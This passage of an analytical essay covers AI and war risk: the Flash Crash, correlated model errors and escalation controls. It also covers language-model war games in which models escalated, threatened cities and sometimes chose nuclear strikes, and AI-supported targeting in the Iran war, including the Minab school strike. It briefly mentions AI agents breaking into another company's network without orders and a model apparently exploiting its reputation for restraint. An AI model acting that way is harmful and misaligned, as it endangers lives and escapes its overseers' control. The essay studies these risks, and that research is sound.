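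Aldrich and his co-authors doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders placed well above the current price, as his were, had little or no effect on later prices. They think the regulators' original explanation fits the data. Sarao's admission doesn't prove that he caused the crash, because a trader can add to an imbalance without causing a crash.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Another study called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that they traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. They and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The study supports the regulators' account but is not fully independent of it, because the regulators had used an early version and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees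 or contractors.

If the finding is right, programs that were working normally produced the crash together, and testing each one alone would not have revealed the danger.

The reason the crash stopped is also uncertain. The regulators credit the five-second halt. Aldrich and his co-authors noticed that reports of share trades had been arriving increasingly late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. They consider this preliminary evidence that the labels helped end the crash. If traders returned because they could tell which data to trust, a pause between armies might achieve little unless commanders also received better information during it.

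### From flash crash to flash war

In an article summarised by the American defence think tank CNAS (2018), the analyst Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces would respond to each other faster than commanders could intervene. This would be a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because actions affect the other side in ways nobody intended or foresaw.

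Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats, and each fleet's software answers a hostile act with 20 per cent more force than it met. If each response takes two seconds, 20 responses take 40 seconds and multiply the force by about 38 (1.2^20). If each response instead uses 20 per cent less force, the force falls to about a tenth of its original level after ten responses (0.8^10). Whether the clash grows therefore depends on the strength of the responses, while their speed affects whether a commander can step in. Both navies could choose weaker responses, though a rival who knew this might attack a little at a time without meeting serious resistance.

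Escalation between automated military systems would be harder to stop and reverse than a market crash. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades after the market closed, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose buying slows the fall, while casualties give both sides a reason to keep fighting. And rival states have no shared authority that can step in, as an exchange can in its own market.

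Other differences make armies safer than markets. A commander can make a battle smaller by ceasing fire, whereas traders who stop buying deepen a crash. Governments can delay their response or disbelieve reports from their systems, as the American general Leonard Perroots did in 1983 when he declined to match the Soviet alert. Ships and troops also take hours or days to move. Clashes at machine speed are most plausible in hacking, radio jamming and missile defence, and a government would usually still have to decide whether to turn one into a wider war. The danger is greatest where the government has committed itself in advance, for example by adopting a policy of launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack.

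### Whether optimisation concentrates risk

The Flash Crash resembles the trade-off that worries pessimists, in which a system works well day to day and then fails on a large scale. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) helps explain such failures in complex, tightly coupled systems such as nuclear power plants, to which Nautilus likens modern markets. Even safety devices can add complexity, as when the New York exchange slowed trading and sent orders elsewhere.

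The theory is most useful to states for identifying where an accident might start. It implies that loosening the coupling would help, and secure second-strike forces do this by letting leaders wait before responding. But the theory doesn't give the probability of an accident, and a long safe record can't refute it because an accident could still happen. It also doesn't show that a large accident would do more harm than the small ones automation prevents.

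The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle made a more direct argument about optimisation in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They studied systems tuned to withstand expected shocks, using a model forest as one example. These systems cope very well with those shocks but are fragile when the shocks change or the design has a flaw.

In a hypothetical example, a forest has ten plots in a row, and a fire burns every plot up to the nearest firebreak. The forester can build at most four firebreaks. Lightning strikes one of the first four plots 99 per cent of the time and one of the other six 1 per cent.

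| Blocks between firebreaks | Average loss with the usual lightning | Average loss if lightning strikes every plot equally | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 plots | 2 plots | 2 plots |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1.05 plots | 4 plots | 6 plots |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.5 plots | 2.4 plots | 3 plots |

The layout with a block of six has the lowest average loss in the usual weather, but it also allows the largest fire and does worst after a distribution shift. Moving one firebreak halves the largest fire and raises the average loss somewhat. Optimisation concentrates risk here because the objective includes only the average loss. A forester who cared more about large fires could choose a different layout.

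The model understates the danger to states in one respect. An enemy looks for weak points, as Hamas did before crossing the Israeli border, whereas lightning isn't aimed at the largest block. The model also has only one planner, so it can't show how a rival would respond to a better defence, or whether war would become more likely.

In *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965), Glenn Snyder discussed the idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, that a stable nuclear balance between rivals can make smaller wars more likely because each side trusts the other not to use nuclear weapons. A common example is Pakistan's move into Kashmir in 1999, when India kept its response limited.

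The paradox predicts more small conflicts but a lower danger of nuclear war, which is nearly the opposite of concentrated risk. By the same logic, if AI made nuclear forces less secure, frightened governments might avoid minor confrontations, but those that still occurred could be more dangerous. The paradox is only a tendency, however, and small wars can still escalate.

### Fewer crises and more danger

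Suppose two nuclear rivals have ten crises a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war. The chance of at least one nuclear war in the decade is about 1 per cent (1 − 0.999^10). After both adopt AI, they have only two crises a decade, but each has a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war. The chance over the decade doubles to about 2 per cent (1 − 0.99^2), even though there are 80 per cent fewer crises.

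The rivals' overall risk of war would be unchanged if each remaining crisis had a 1 in 200 chance of leading to war. Prevention has therefore made them safer only if the crises that still happen are less than five times as dangerous as before.

A higher average danger per crisis doesn't prove that AI has done harm. Perhaps eight of the original ten crises were harmless and the other two each carried a 1 in 200 chance of war. If better forecasting prevented those eight, the average danger would rise fivefold while the total risk stayed at 1 per cent. The total would rise only if something, such as faster weapons or misplaced confidence in a forecast, made the remaining crises more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

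People would struggle to tell from experience which of these had happened, because the chance of a century without nuclear war would still be about 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent before AI.

### When rivals share the same mistakes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures, in which the same cause makes many systems fail together, among the dangers of interacting AI agents. Software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies, all with the same flaws. Hammond and colleagues add that developers test today's systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

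Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The study did not test military decisions, but armies would probably want the most accurate models.

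Shared suppliers can also cause failures. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and other services in several countries. Amazon traced the fault to automated programs that interfered with each other and left an internet address record blank.

Suppose two rival states each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a military exercise for an attack. If their errors are independent, at least one state errs in about 2 per cent of exercises, and both err in 1 in 10,000. If they use identical models with the same data, they always err together, in 1 per cent of exercises. Errors by at least one state are then about half as common, but both states err 100 times as often, and each one's alarm seems to confirm the other's.

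Shared errors do less harm in bargaining, where a common forecast can help even if it is wrong. If both governments trusted a common model and gave it the same information, it would therefore be safer to use it for advising negotiators than for detecting attacks.

There is much less evidence from armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in November 2026 that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war were still lacking, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Simulations, including war games in which language models make the decisions, are one way to develop such scenarios.

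### Trading halts for armies

After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges began a pilot scheme that paused trading in any included share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests similar automatic halts for military AI. A government could install these without its rival's consent, for instance by making its boats stop firing after a set number of shots. But an enemy could trigger the halt on purpose and then attack. The right threshold is also hard to choose, since none of the market-wide circuit breakers already in place in 2010 triggered during the crash.

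Defense One (2015) proposes a "human circuit breaker" and contrasts the Flash Crash with Petrov's decision. A person could do little during a 40-second clash between boats, but could still decide whether to bring in aircraft and missiles.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. He models it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union forbade their ships to simulate attacks on each other and arranged regular meetings to review incidents. An equivalent for uncrewed boats might set minimum distances and forbid certain manoeuvres. Programmers could build these rules into the boats' software, where they would operate at machine speed. The other side could check compliance by watching the boats instead of inspecting the code. The rules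 could cover only situations that their drafters had foreseen, and a state planning an attack could exploit them.

A communication channel is slower but more flexible. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American text to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

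The channel was still under development in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

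If American AI agents broke into a Chinese computer network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the intrusion. Beijing would have reason to doubt this, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same. A warning would be more convincing if it explained how to stop the intrusion and arrived before Beijing had discovered it, because a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give that help.

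A call between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The refusal did little harm, because the balloon had drifted for days and its destruction threatened no one's forces. In a clash between automated weapons, an unanswered call could leave each government to infer the other's intentions from what its weapons were doing.

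## War games played by language models

War games let researchers watch automated players react to one another without risking a real clash. Researchers can also use them as a rough test of the argument that AI makes war less likely, by recording how well each player predicts its rival and whether the two reach a settlement.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) included a war game with human and machine decision-makers. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario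 changed, according to a summary of the study in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game with no human players. In each simulation, one language model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no conflict, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the scenario without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Every model also kept building up its countries' armed forces, although disarmament was one of the available actions.

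Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of the actions of the four models trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people rate as helpful and harmless. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." But GPT-4-Base also did not reliably follow instructions, so some of its strikes may reflect confusion more than aggression. Rivera and colleagues add that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, though no human team played this one.

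### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment so far, a tournament run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

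A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its rival's credibility.
2. It forecast the rival's next action.
3. It wrote a signal declaring what it would do, and separately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once. Neither model saw the other's signal before acting.
5. The side that had escalated further gained territory, in proportion to the gap.
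6. Any action at a nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

A side won the game outright if it led by five points of territory. Otherwise, the side holding more territory when time ran out won.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. Returning to the pre-crisis lines scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000. Eight kinds of concession had negative numbers.

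| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Strategic war therefore happened twice for GPT-5.2 and once for Gemini, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and accidents escalated both to strategic war (1,000).

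Payne describes the second column as tactical nuclear use, but it covers every action numbered 450 or more, including threats against cities. It may therefore overstate how often the models fired a nuclear weapon. Accidents may also have inflated the figures, since one step up from a nuclear threat (350) is a tactical strike.

In about 650 choices, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made a concession, whether a symbolic gesture of restraint or a withdrawal. The most accommodating action they chose was a return to the pre-crisis lines, which they picked 45 times.

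Threats seldom worked. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. The rival de-escalated in 4 of the 28 cases where a model took an action at the level of a tactical strike or above.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted the models to consider telling their rivals about the accidents, but none described an escalation as unintended. The rivals treated accidents as deliberate aggression or as a sign of the other leader's character. Pulling back on the next turn would have made such an admission more believable, but under these rules a model that pulled back could lose territory.

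### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. When different models played each other, the results with deadlines were almost the reverse of those without.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
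| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

With a deadline, Claude and Gemini behaved much as they had without one, but GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. In one contest over mineral deposits, the side holding more territory on turn 15 would take everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In its written reasoning, it explained its choice by noting that there was "no future turn to recover".

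In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through. Claude interpreted this as weakening resolve and predicted a demonstration explosion at most. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead, and won because of the gap between their actions.

Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it had made a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini called the next threat a bluff and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical strikes, which an accident then turned into strategic war.

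Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The record of that last turn gives little sign of a trick, because GPT-5.2 signalled the same nuclear campaign it chose. The rules kept Gemini from seeing the signal in time.

### Why good forecasters missed the decisive move

These mistakes are examples of distribution shift in predicting an opponent. Claude and Gemini had learned how GPT-5.2 behaved when it could still recover later, and they used that record to predict what it would do when it no longer could.

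A record of restraint can become more misleading as it gets longer. One statistical rule estimates the chance of a first nuclear strike on the next turn as 1 in n + 2 after n turns without one, which gives 1 in 5 after three turns and 1 in 20 after 18. If the rival is losing and a deadline is near, the estimate keeps falling while the rival's reason to strike grows. If the strike came on the last turn of a 20-turn game, a player who had predicted restraint on every turn would lose despite being right 95 per cent of the time.

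A better forecaster would have asked what GPT-5.2 stood to gain from each option on the final turns. Both sides knew the deadline and the rules for winning, so this needed no secret information. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it forecast only a threat. Governments have a harder task, because they may not know that a rival faces a deadline, set for example by an election, a failing economy or a weapon about to become obsolete.

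In Payne's war games, the models' forecasts of their rivals' actions look fairly accurate overall. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Depending on the model, between 51 and 66 per cent of forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate the rival's aggression and Gemini to overestimate it, while Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

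However, a margin of 50 points is generous at the lower end of the scale. A forecast of border raids (50) would count as accurate whether the rival only sent a formal protest (3) or bombed targets deep inside the country (90), a difference that would matter a great deal to a diplomat. The same margin decided whether an action matched its signal, so a country that announced sweeping sanctions (30) and then sent in its army (70) counted as having kept its word.

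### How far the rules produced the results

With only 21 games, luck could explain some of the pattern. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation for the reversal. The change in GPT-5.2's use of nuclear options is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

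The deadline may not have caused the change. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one, and the scenarios with deadlines differed from those without in other ways. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that waiting meant "certain destruction". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the execution of the country's leaders and that "all options must be considered". Either might make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

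Two details support Payne's explanation. The mineral contest threatened economic decline rather than annihilation, yet GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on its last turn. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds, before he enforced the deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back even when the scenario described striking first as necessary for survival. Running every scenario with and without enforced deadlines would settle the matter with little effort.

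The scoring is a more serious problem because it rewarded escalation directly. A model that held back against an aggressive opponent lost territory, and if both held back, neither gained. Threats against cities also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player had a reason to use a small one first to give such threats full weight. GPT-5.2's failure without deadlines may show only that restraint loses in a game that rewards escalation.

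The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, backing down would make allies defect, and in another it would bring challenges worldwide. Real leaders hear such arguments from their advisers, but they also hear about the dead, the cost and the chance of a deal. In the game, a side could win if it launched and the other did not, and it would not have to govern a ruined country afterwards.

Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic concern is that officials would rely on models for advice. A model might draft a list of options or estimate how a rival would respond, and tired officials might accept its answer out of automation bias. The tournament shows that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of its restraint in another. It can't show how often officials would follow a model's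 advice, or whether they would do better without it.

### Later tests with single questions

Jensen and colleagues, from the American think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked language models directly for advice. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

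Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of these answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and attacks rose by only 4 percentage points when it was told that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The increase was far larger in Payne's deadline games. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference probably comes from the task, since a single question has no score to win and no opponent who has just taken territory.

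The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official could therefore repeat a question until the model gives the advice they want. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time, an official who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.9^10). A hawkish official might then report only that answer, although a fair summary would include all ten.

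The country in the decision-maker's role affected the models' choices more than the added sentences did. On average the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. But an American official who used such a model to guess North Korea's next move would need to know whether the forecast reflected North Korean policy or exaggerated it. An exaggerated forecast could increase the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

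A single question can also produce extreme results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics.

GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and the language of the prompt. It did so even when its side was certain to win without a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given an English prompt, launched in 97 per cent of runs when it was losing, 93 per cent when the sides were level and 40 per cent when it was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing, but never when the sides were level or it was winning.

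These results cast doubt on whether GPT-5.2 has a firm limit on nuclear war, even though it never deliberately chose the top step in Payne's tournament. But Touchent designed the vignette so that launching was always the winning move, and he used the board game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked about a nuclear strike directly. The experiment measures what the models do in a game with the moral questions removed. A model that refuses a direct request may be safer in an embassy than its score suggests, unless someone there presents the request as a game.

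### Making the models less aggressive

Touchent found that changing the language could reduce launches in the case where Claude Sonnet was already winning. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When the prompt was also in Japanese, the rate was 7 per cent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral consequences and human lives, though the prompt had not.

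The effect is too unreliable to serve as a safeguard. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. The instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although it seems harmless and does not mention war. An office that tested the model without such an instruction and added it later might not realise how much the model's behaviour had changed.

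Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried simpler remedies in a partial repeat of Rivera and colleagues' game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version of the game ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
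| Make its choice of words less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. The request to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. All versions still became more hostile over the 14 days.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the aggression in earlier experiments came from careless set-up, and the remedies cost nothing. They tested these remedies on Mistral-7B, a small model that they regard as a hard test because it had little safety training. But a method that works on one small model may fail on a larger one. Making the output less random makes a model more consistent but does not improve its judgement. If its most likely answer is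 a mistake, it will repeat that mistake more often.

The score doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, which governments care about. In Elbaum and Panter's game, the same model with the same prompt ran all eight countries, so they all became calmer together. Payne's games without deadlines suggest that a country that held back alone might lose. GPT-5.2 held back in those games, its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every time. A government that expected its rivals to exploit its restraint might remove the calming prompt, and they could not easily check which prompt it was using.

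Training on human feedback has the same weakness if only one side uses it. Payne thinks such training may explain GPT-5.2's restraint, and suggests that it created a high threshold for escalation that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He can't test this without access to OpenAI's training data. Even at its most aggressive, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets, which fits his idea. That description would do little to reassure the other side in a crisis if it could see the strikes but not the model's reasoning.

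### Forecasts without settlements

Payne's models often predicted their opponents well but never bargained, although the hopeful argument is that players who predict each other well will avoid fights that leave both worse off. Claude was the most accurate forecaster, and in games without deadlines it used its predictions to decide how far it could push opponents. The satellite research would suggest a similar competitive use of an advantage that one side keeps to itself.

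This is evidence against the idea that a good predictor will be peaceful by default. It is much weaker evidence against the bargaining model, because the players in Payne's game had little reason to look for a bargaining range. One side could gain territory only if the other lost it, and although combat wore down both armies, only territory counted towards victory.

The forecasts were also the wrong kind for reaching a settlement, because Payne's models privately predicted the rival's next move rather than how the war would end. Two opposing models could have predicted each other's next moves perfectly and still disagreed about who would win.

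When models played against copies of themselves, the outcome depended heavily on what each side wanted. Two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns in a crisis over alliances, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. In both games, the models rated their opponents as highly credible. That credibility gave the GPT-5.2 copies a reason to expect restraint and the Claude copies a reason to escalate quickly.

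In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked older models to rate their willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100, while varying seven facts about the proposed war. For GPT-4o mini, raising the odds of victory from 30 per cent or less to at least 70 per cent raised the rating by about 23 points, and strong public support raised it by about 26. Heavy military casualties, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points.

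These figures don't prove that the model gives too little weight to the losses from war, because nobody can say how many deaths should offset a 40-point rise in the chance of winning. But an adviser that did underweight those losses would narrow the bargaining range, just as a weapon that reduced them would. Willingness to invade also differed widely between models, averaging 2 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so two governments that used different models could receive very different advice about the same war.

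Some evidence suggests that models will propose deals when the format allows it. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an extra option, "None of the above", which let the model write its own recommendation. In the arms control scenarios, the models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Payne's models had no comparable way to make an offer conditional on the other side's move in the same turn.

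A fairer test of the hopeful argument would have two models divide a prize, part of which would be destroyed if they went to war. Researchers could give some pairs a shared forecast of who would win and other pairs separate forecasts, then count the settlements in each group. They could also let one side grow stronger halfway through, to see whether the models still reached agreements when neither could be sure the other would keep them.

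## AI-supported targeting in recent wars

The language models in those war games chose their own moves. In real wars, armed forces have mostly used AI in decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. The United States used one to plan its attacks on Iran in 2026. Israel used several in Gaza after October 2023. Ukraine has combined shared digital maps with drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack.

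### Target selection in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system gets from data to a strike:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications supply data. In 2024 the system drew on 179 sources for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.
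2. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check its labels.
3. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, answers analysts' questions, looks for patterns over time and helps develop plans.
4. Another program ranks the aircraft and missiles that could attack, by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

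Strikes on fixed sites can also start from entries in an intelligence database. According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It could also recommend weapons and assess the legal grounds for a strike. RTÉ reported Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days.

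American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, or about 320 a day after the first day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and the enemy's air defences, so these figures can't show how much of the increase came from AI.

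Analysts can prepare targets faster without giving each one less thought. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, software that cut collection time by 90 per cent would let the same staff handle nearly eight times as many targets while analysing each for just as long. This supports CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse, provided commanders don't cut the time for analysis.

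More targets can mean more mistakes. If 1 per cent of targets were wrong, a day with 100 targets would produce one mistake on average, and a day with 1,000 would produce ten. To keep the average at one, an army would have to cut its error rate to 0.1 per cent.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security, an American legal website, considers a lawful target. The school's plot had once belonged to the base, but by 2017 the school had separate walls and entrances, and by 2018 satellite images showed a football pitch and painted playground markings.

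The fullest account of the mistake is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

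If that account is right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the data was sound, an error of omission like those in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that gives a different account. Three unnamed sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program or if the staff who trusted Maven never saw them. But the two accounts suggest different remedies, because improving the alerts would not help if officers ignored them.

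The New York Times (2026) reported the inquiry's preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike. In September, United Nations investigators published their own findings, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises.

| Claim about the Minab strike | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The United States hit the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency | People briefed on the Pentagon inquiry, in The New York Times | Preliminary finding, unpublished |
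| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry, in the Los Angeles Times | Reported finding, unpublished |
| Senior officers ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence | Three unnamed CNN sources, in The New Arab | Allegation |
| The United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target | UN fact-finding mission | Published finding |
| There is no evidence that the software was at fault | Palantir | Company's statement |

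The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Its finding concerns the failure to verify the target, regardless of what part the software played. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold back the American report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. I know of no sign that the Pentagon had released it by early December.

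Other decisions made a mistake more likely. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the school. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person more than 12 working weeks. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* notes that Hegseth had also promised "no stupid rules of engagement".

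Outdated data also caused mistaken strikes before armies had AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners misidentified the building and databases failed to show that the embassy had moved there. At Minab, Maven probably changed how many targets planners could approve in the time available, and therefore how much attention each one received.

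Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some. But the tool can't find a contradiction if some of the conflicting evidence is in a system it can't read, as the analyst's 2019 note was.

### Israeli target generation in Gaza

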